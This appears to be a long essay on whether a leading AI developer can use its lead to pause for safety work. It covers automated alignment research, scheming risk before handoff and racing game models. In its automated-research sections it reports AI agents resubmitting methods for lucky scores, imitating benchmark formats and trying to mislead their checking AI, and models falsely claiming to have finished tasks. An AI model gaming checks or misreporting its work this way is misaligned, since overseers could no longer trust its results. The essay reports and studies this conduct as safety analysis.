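A company with a six-month lead that keeps one month in reserve for after the handoff can pause for five months. Suppose AI labour is 20 times faster than human labour during the pause. If 80 per cent of the work speeds up, research goes 1/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 4.2, times faster overall, and the company gets about 21 months of ordinary research done in the five months. If only 50 per cent speeds up, research goes about 1.9 times faster, and the company gets about 9.5 months' worth done.

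How much AI will speed up AI research at the start of the pause is very uncertain, and Larsen's 80 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 100 times. The table below applies these speed-ups to safety work, along with the threefold speed-up at which the preparation phase ends.

| Speed of AI labour | Research in five months if 50% of the work speeds up | Research in five months if 80% speeds up |
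|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.5 months | 10.7 months |
| 5 times | 8.3 months | 13.9 months |
| 20 times | 9.5 months | 20.8 months |
| 100 times | 9.9 months | 24.0 months |

Once AI labour is 20 times faster, making it faster still adds little. If half the work has to continue at its old pace, a five-month pause can never produce more than ten months' worth of research at that pace. The table also shows that the benefit of pausing late depends on how much of the work speeds up. If 80 per cent does, waiting until AI labour is 20 times faster instead of 3 nearly doubles the research the company gets from its pause. If only 50 per cent does, waiting adds just two months of research, which may not justify the risk of having a more powerful and possibly misaligned AI.

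Greenblatt also expects safety research to speed up less than AI research as a whole. He estimates that during the period when AI makes AI research 3 to 15 times faster, safety research will go about 3 times faster on average. In one estimate, he calculates the safety speed-up by raising the general speed-up to the power of 0.6. A twentyfold speed-up of AI research would then make safety research about 6 times faster, so five months would yield 30 months' worth of safety research. In the formula above, this would require about 88 per cent of safety work to speed up, which is more optimistic than either example.

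Some people hope for much more from automated research. *What's the short timeline plan?*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical model that compresses 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, that share would have to be more than 99 per cent. If waiting for people or long experiments still took up even 2 per cent of the original time, a company could get at most 50 years of research done in one year.

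However, the share of work that AI can speed up may change. AI might learn to predict which experiments will fail, so that researchers can skip them, or find a short test that gives the same information as a long one. It might also replace some human judgement, though only if people have good reason to trust it. But the share could also shrink if AI writes so much research that people have more to review.

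### Automated alignment researchers

There is already evidence that AI can do some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
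| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that uses a trick to get past its training |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
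| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the research literature. Then five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper. Another AI checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum for the others to build on.

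The score measured how far a method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result on three to five benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even one benchmark. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

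For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. These results make it less likely that the agents had merely learned to satisfy particular benchmarks.

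Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

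The team acknowledges that the contest was uneven. The people had to submit an idea without testing and improving it, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which benefited from luck. The study therefore doesn't show that AI is faster than a human team that can run its own experiments, and we can't use it to set the value of *s* in the formula. But AI could easily try many ideas when each test took half an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference, so people may not need to choose the direction, at least in this kind of work.

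In another experiment, a weaker model helped align a stronger one, as a leader would need one to do before a handoff. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some, but not most, of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, so the two versions could differ in many other ways. Sonnet 5 was also only two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace.

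Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts in the main experiments, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the AI that checked their plans. None of these attempts became the method that the team reported for a failure. Still, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the team warns that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or select only favourable results.

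### Problems without a reliable test

The ten failures all have tests that quickly show whether a fix has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important parts of alignment research lack such tests. The paper is by researchers at AISI, which also measured the gap in cyber abilities. They worry that automated research could persuade a company that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

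Before a handoff, the company has to estimate how likely its next AI is to be scheming. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, because it can't give the AI a real chance to take over and see what happens. It then has to judge how well this evidence predicts the AI's behaviour when it has real power. Experts can get this judgement wrong in the same direction, and an AI that learns from their approval will learn to repeat their mistakes.

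Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a company runs five tests, each with a 10 per cent chance of missing a scheming AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. But if all five depend on the same false assumption, the chance may be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues think AI could make this problem worse, because copies of one model share the same training and may repeat the same errors in thousands of studies, which would make the company more confident but no safer.

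People make such mistakes too, but reviewers may find mistakes harder to spot when an AI does the research. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. A human reviewer might not look for a mistake that no human would make. Training on human approval also removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose the remaining errors, but with a very powerful AI, the company might discover its error only after the AI has caused a catastrophe.

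Current models sometimes misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 per cent of the time. Testers can detect this because they know the tasks are impossible, but a company that asks an AI to solve alignment doesn't know in advance whether the AI can do it.

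The authors think automation might still work. Developers could train AI on problems that people can check and hope that its good research habits carry over to problems they can't. They could also split a hard judgement into smaller questions that people can answer. Both approaches still need research, and people would have to judge whether either had worked. The share of the work that AI can safely speed up may therefore be much smaller than the share it can do.

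Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They add that some serious failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. An agent whose training runs take half an hour can make dozens of attempts in 48 hours, but if each test takes five days, a five-month pause allows only about 30 tests in a row. Alignment could therefore improve more slowly than general ability, for which developers get quicker feedback.

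### Weeks, six months or three years

Under the same assumptions, leads of different lengths allow very different amounts of research. The figures in the table below are based on AI labour being 20 times faster throughout the pause and the company keeping one month for after the handoff. They leave out theft and the extra margin for misjudging rivals.

| Lead | Length of pause | Research if 50% of the work speeds up | Research if 80% speeds up |
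|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Under 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 6 months | 5 months | 9.5 months | 21 months |
| 3 years | 35 months | 5.6 years | 12 years |

A company seven weeks ahead could use its pause to correct failures it already knows how to measure. The work with Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours, so similar work would fit in that time. The company might also complete one round of audit and retraining, but if the audit found signs of scheming, it would have no time to try a different approach. It would also have no spare time in case it had misjudged its rivals.

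With so little time, most of the preparation has to happen before the pause. *What's the short timeline plan?* sets out what a company should do if it refuses to delay by more than three months. At a minimum, it must protect its model weights against very capable attackers by the time AI can replace a top researcher. It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, for example tenfold, isn't successfully scheming. To make this easier to check, developers should keep AI systems writing out their reasoning in language people can read, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use. The author admits that a company in too much of a hurry to pause might also refuse to pay for this.

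A company six months ahead could make about ten attempts at the audit and retraining in the earlier example. It could investigate why a fix had failed, try another method, and create misaligned models to see whether its tests detect them. But it would have to rely on AI for much of the research and hand off without fully understanding the results. If the handoff needed a new scientific idea that would normally take two years to develop and test, five months would be enough only if AI could speed up more than 80 per cent of that work.

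With three years, the company could pause before its AI was capable enough for handoff, study it, then continue and pause again. It could run a month-long test, change the model in response and repeat this many times. People could check more of the AI's arguments themselves, and the company could abandon a whole line of research that wasn't working. Three years might even make an alternative to handoff possible. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that a huge effort using powerful AI could produce whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human mind on a computer, in three to five years. Humans, or minds derived from them, could then work at the speed of AI.

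No company or country has such a lead, and even Anthropic hopes for no more than two years from export controls. The AI Futures Project would rather have governments slow everyone down. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2040*, argues for roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments bring about this slower decade, so no company needs a ten-year lead.

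## Does being ahead reduce the pressure to cut safety?

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. According to the racing argument, the leader will do this because a developer that nobody is about to overtake gains little from cutting corners. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman put this idea into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and Bostrom used the model a year later in *Superintelligence*. In the model, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Later models support this result only under certain conditions, mainly because they give the follower more possible actions.

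### The leader's safety level

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

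A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds another team winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by going below *s* − *D*, so its payoff from winning is just under *s* − *D*. If it stands back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

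*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can go up to *D*/*e* and still win. Going lower would add risk for no benefit, while going higher would let the follower win with a less safe AI. Since safety can't exceed 1,

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result for the gap between the top two of any number of teams.

If the gap is 0.3 and *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would do so because a nearly 20 per cent chance of success is better than the zero it gets from standing back. With the same gap and *e* = 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 per cent. To win, the follower would have to go below 0.3, for a payoff of just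 under 0.3. Standing back gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it does slightly better by letting the safer leader win.

Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the gap. Once enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can afford complete safety.

The gap *D* is the lead divided by the time a team could save by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save 20 months, a six-month lead is a gap of 0.3. If it would save only six months, the same lead is a gap of 1, and the leader can be completely safe even against a bitter enemy.

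### More teams and more information

To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. They compare what happens when teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or none at all. They thought the last case was close to the AI research of the time, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build.

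Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are publicly known, having more teams increases the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is *μ*/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, which is 0.67 for two teams and 0.33 for five when *μ* = 2. For a given gap, the number of teams doesn't affect the danger. This version of the model therefore supports a long lead, and supports having fewer developers only if that lengthens the lead.

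More teams can even reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

Information raises the risk in the table because it can reveal a close race. If two teams know they are level, each knows that the smallest cut in safety would decide the race, so they keep cutting until no precautions remain. A team that doesn't know its position has less to gain from a small cut, because the cut probably won't change who wins.

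But knowing the gap also lets a leader that is far ahead take fewer risks, and this benefit can outweigh the added danger when the race is close. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if all capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. The chance is lowest, at 50 per cent, if no team knows any team's capability, even its own.

### Followers that gamble

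In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower threatens to cut corners but never wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the follower can take a risk to try to win. Two states gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology, and in each period they can wait or deploy a version of it. The closer a version is to the limit of what a state knows how to build, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that waits long enough can master the technology and use it safely, but its rival may win first.

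In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a gap is safer than a tie if enmity is moderate or the follower's cruder technology works poorly, because the follower then holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the cruder technology works well, the follower gambles on deploying it. A tie is then safer, because a follower that has caught up can deploy equally powerful technology that it understands better. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

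Stafford and colleagues compare competing states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but those slightly behind the leaders can win only by cutting a corner. So extending a small lead could at first increase the danger, if it makes a rival that was level desperate enough to cut corners on safety. A leader can sometimes avoid this by sharing other discoveries with a follower that gives up the dangerous technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that whether such a deal can work depends partly on the size of the gap.

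*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by philosophers, also finds that a lead can make the leader careful and leave the follower reckless. In its model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if the other races.

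Suppose the winner takes everything, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, and small differences in capability matter a lot (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation). If the two states are equally capable, the paper's formulas allow two stable outcomes. Either both race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or both pause, with no risk in this model. If one state has a capability advantage of 0.3, it pauses whatever the other does, but the follower races. The follower wins about 18 per cent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.18 × 15 per cent, or about 3 per cent. A lead therefore reduces the risk only if equal rivals would not have trusted each other enough to pause.

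### Does the leader give up its lead?

A leader that pauses lets the follower catch up, so its decision depends on what it expects to happen next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms racing while safety research advances steadily. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level and safety research has caught up, both advance at the pace of safety research. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much profit by waiting and its existing AI would remain dangerous in the meantime.

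In one numerical example, the leader starts level with safety research and has twice the follower's capability. It slows down if it expects the follower to do the same after catching up. If it expects the follower to race forever, its payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing, so a profit-maximising leader races, though the difference is small. Even though it is ahead, the leader would need some confidence that the follower will slow down later before slowing down itself.

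Another model by the same two economists, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), provides stronger support for a sole developer. In this model, firms can stop developing AI but can't start again. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two competing firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. A rival's progress may increase the proportional gain in profit from a firm's own progress and never reduces it, so the last firm still developing has no reason to stop earlier than a monopolist. But a monopolist doesn't stop at the safest point either, because it weighs the gain from further progress only against its own expected loss of profits in a disaster and ignores what everyone else would lose.

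In Fudenberg and Koh's model, information can make the race safer, which is the opposite of its effect in the table. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so they can't respond to each other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, so a firm that stops wants its rival to see this and stop too. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. But if the firms only partly trust each other, faster detection can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. It may still be safer for rivals to know whether each has stopped than to know exactly how close the race is.

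*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of having more developers. In its model, labs start level and choose how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Developers | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
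|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. With three labs, the threshold is 8.3 per cent a month. With one, only *r* remains, or 0.25 per cent, which is also the threshold under a common rule. A sole developer would therefore take the same 69 months.

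Gan chose the figures for three labs to match a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are not a forecast. A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe for three racing labs by 69 percentage points if that chance starts at 75 per cent, but by 21 points if it starts at 25 per cent. For the cases in the table, he also assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs.

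The model provides little evidence about an established lead, because its labs start level. But it shows how little one lab can achieve by slowing down alone. If one of the three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

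Gan finds that labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, because no lab could then get ahead by hurrying. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the race is as reckless as possible when no lab is ahead, because a small cut in precautions is enough to win. Racing pressure can therefore fall when one lab's lead is too large to catch or when labs are tied and none can pull ahead. It is greatest when the winner is still uncertain and speed can decide the race. However, Gan's result depends on publication being complete and immediate, and he leaves out foreign rivals that could use the published findings.

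### Prizes, precautions and finish lines

Most of these models assume a valuable prize for coming first. If second place is nearly as good, followers have less reason to take risks. In the example from Roussel and colleagues, the follower pauses too if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7. In Gan's calculation for three labs, making a head start half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

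A key issue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is whether the first developer of superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. Officials who believe it could may accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of the AI rather than fall behind. Aschenbrenner's case also rests on this belief. A follower that shares it has more reason to take such a risk, unless it is so far behind that it gives up.

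Leaders and followers may also not know how far apart they are. Racing promotes secrecy, according to the same article, and developers already keep some models to themselves. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger secret lead before its rival can respond, so an agreement to go slowly may fail. A leader that can't see its follower's progress may also hurry because it misjudges the gap.

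The models also assume that every precaution slows development. In the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race*, one reader objected that an AI must be safe in some respects to work in the real world, so developers already have a reason to provide that much safety. This is plausible for preventing hallucinations, which annoy customers, but less so for testing whether an AI is scheming, since a scheming AI may be an excellent product until it acts on its plans. The models apply best to precautions like these tests, which are also the kind a leader would need time for before a handoff.

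Armstrong and colleagues model the race as ending when the first team builds its AI. Roussel and colleagues do the same, though they admit that a loser might go on to build its own. Suppose a leader's AI has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, and a careless follower's AI, finished a year later, has a 60 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 57 per cent. A careful leader raises the first figure, but unless it also prevents the second AI's development or protects the world from it, its lead may only delay a disaster.

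### Competing to be safer

Rivals can also push each other to be more careful. Forethought suggests they might look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and sell safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A sole Western project would lose these incentives, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes. Rules could replace some of this pressure, but a powerful project might be able to change them more easily than it could escape a competitor.

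*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which the risk of exposure can make safety more profitable. Two teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores precautions may be found out and lose its income. Suppose ignoring precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. Against a safe rival, its share rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the chance of exposure is *p*, its expected share of the income is 0.6(1 − *p*), which is less than 0.5 once *p* exceeds one in six. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and any prize at the end of the race. Rivals that inspect each other's systems would raise *p*, and customers can punish an exposed company more easily if they have another supplier.

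Drug companies compete fiercely without a general race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to approval rules, liability, reputation, and the preferences of patients, doctors and insurers. Most AI products, by contrast, need little or no approval, and customers struggle to judge how safe they are. Approval rules and liability could also restrain a sole developer, so the drug industry isn't clear evidence that having several developers is safer. It does suggest that competition is safer when somebody tests the products.

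*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that companies may profit from safe AI if the market or the threat of regulation demands it, but warns that competition may distort this incentive. It proposes that rival labs work together on safety research, so that they could share the cost of precautions while remaining separate companies that can criticise each other.

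Some of the evidence that rivals make developers hurry comes from the developers themselves. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Such statements are easy to make, and neither man had to show that he would pause.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind took more risks. The researchers conclude that attitudes to risk alone can't explain these choices, and a simple model in which players respond to each other reproduced the pattern. A leader's behaviour may therefore affect how much care its rivals take.

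A related game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), played by language models, shows how much such experiments leave out. A safe choice moves a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half. After five rounds, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending each round, and the company in front wins the prize. Unsafe choices increase the risk of a setback only for the company that makes them. The game has no customers who prefer the safer company. The language models also played more extreme strategies than people do.

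Forethought is unsure whether competition improves or harms AI safety overall, and offers no data to settle the question. A better test would track real developers' safety spending, testing and release delays as their leads grew and shrank. It would also compare companies whose customers could judge safety with those whose customers could not.

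## What still pushes a leader to hurry?

A company may be a year ahead of its competitors without knowing it. It can test the models they sell, but not the ones they are still training or keep for their own use, so it has to guess how close they are. If it suspects that one of them is right behind, it will feel much the same pressure as a company in a close race. It may also hurry for reasons unrelated to competitors, such as revenue.

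### Rivals the leader can't see

American companies can study the leading Chinese models because most of them are open-weight. But Anthropic reports that Chinese developers seem to be starting to withhold their best models, and it calls estimates of the American lead "necessarily uncertain". On the ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

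A follower might also steal the leader's weights or discover a much better training method, and either could erase a long lead at once. People disagree about how likely this is. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians see the same uncertainty differently, even within one government. If a pause needs all of them to agree, it will last only as long as the most worried among them accept it.

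Suppose a leader believes it is 12 months ahead but sees a 20 per cent chance that a hidden rival is only 2 months behind. Each month the leader pauses, its rivals catch up by a month.

| Length of pause | Chance that a rival overtakes the leader |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 months | 0% |
| More than 2 and up to 12 months | 20% |
| More than 12 months | 100% |

A leader might think there is an 80 per cent chance that its lead is 12 months and a 20 per cent chance that a closer rival makes it only 2. Its average estimate is then 10 months (0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2). It can pause for 12 months if it accepts a 25 per cent chance of losing its lead, but for only 2 if it accepts a 5 per cent chance, even though the closer rival probably doesn't exist.

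The leader's choice depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a rival than to overestimate one. A leader that overestimates its rivals gives up ten months of safety work, while one that underestimates them may lose the lead. If using those ten months carries a 20 per cent risk of losing the lead, they are worth it only if losing the lead is less than 50 times as bad as giving up one month of safety work. An official who thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world would probably stop the safety work after two months.

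Additional suspected rivals make the leader more nervous even if its real lead stays the same. If there are three possible hidden rivals, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of existing, the chance that at least one exists is 49 per cent. Even a leader that accepts a 25 per cent risk would then end its pause after two months. Better information has the opposite effect. If inspectors or spies could lower the chance of a single hidden rival from 20 to 4 per cent, the cautious leader could pause for a year.

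The example probably exaggerates how fast known followers would catch up, because they learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies held back each model for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Restricting American companies' compute or their use of AI in research would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts it would eliminate it.

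*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing compute. It estimates that America has ten times as much as China, which it equates to a lead of one or two years, and argues that safety rules would have too small an effect to matter. Neither argument would reassure a leader worried about a hidden rival that makes its own discoveries.

### Luck and secrecy in a race

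Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Two states again choose how many precautions to take, and a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level. But the better performer doesn't always win. If the two states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

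1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. If two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 62 per cent at *m* = 5, and to 73 per cent at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the leader's safety again depends only on the gap and enmity.

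For two bitter enemies that know each other's capability, the paper's equations give these chances of disaster:

| Gap in capability | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 71% | 70% |

A lead of 0.3 lowers the risk by 30 percentage points when the better performer always wins, but by only 5 points when luck also matters, at *m* = 5. With more luck, a state gains less by cutting corners, so even evenly matched rivals take some precautions. But the follower, which is less careful than the leader, also wins more often. At *m* = 10, the follower wins 29 per cent of the time, with a safety level of 0.14. A lead therefore reduces risk less when nobody can tell which research will succeed.

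Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could accurately forecast how long a bomb would take to build. It then spent far more on development and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, became less careful. They warn that hype can have the same effect if it makes states think progress is more certain than it is.

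As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities makes states more careful if their capabilities are far apart and less careful if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only in decisive races. In one of their examples, with high enmity, this happens once *m* exceeds 6. Below that, a leader would make the race safer by proving how far ahead it is.

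In the model, both sides take fewer precautions if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each gets less of the benefit of its own care. The model also implies that a democracy, which presumably minds a disaster more than an autocracy does, is less careful when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles because it thought it was behind, when it was already ahead or soon would be. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

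The United States learned of its mistake in 1961, yet by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of these missiles, so fear of a hidden Soviet lead can't explain the later build-up. Similarly, uncertainty about Germany's progress helped drive the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

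### Pressures that need no rival

Investors give a leader a reason to hurry besides the fear of coming second, which the racing argument assumes is its main reason. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was "currently winning that AI race" when he called for slower progress in September 2026, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors that it could eventually compete for $30 trillion in revenue. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that people expected the listing to value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Investors who pay that much will want rapid growth, however far behind the nearest competitor is.

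A longer lead can even make delay more expensive. If customers can't buy anything comparable elsewhere, a company can charge more for its best model, so it loses more each month it holds the model back. Amodei seems to recognise the problem. In a January 2026 essay, he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", according to Quartz.

Commercial interest can also favour a slowdown that applies to everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic, because new companies would struggle to afford the required safeguards. A leader with this motive would support rules that bind its competitors but still have little reason to pause alone.

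Staff can push a leader to hurry or to be more careful. Researchers may leave a company that stops building more capable models, and those who own shares benefit from its growth. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in such practices. At least one researcher also left Anthropic because he thought it wasn't careful enough. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety, resigned partly over changes to Anthropic's safety policy.

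Politicians may be harder for a leader to resist. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes a slowdown because, in his words, "whoever wins AI wins". If he has promised voters that America will stay ahead, any pause can look like a broken promise, however long the lead. A government can also pressure a company directly. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's Pentagon contracts or label the company a supply chain risk unless it changed its terms for military use. That dispute was about how the military could use Claude, but a government could make the same threats against a company that wanted to slow down.

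Even a leader without investors, competitors or political masters would have a good reason to hurry, because delay withholds the benefits of AI. This reason is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

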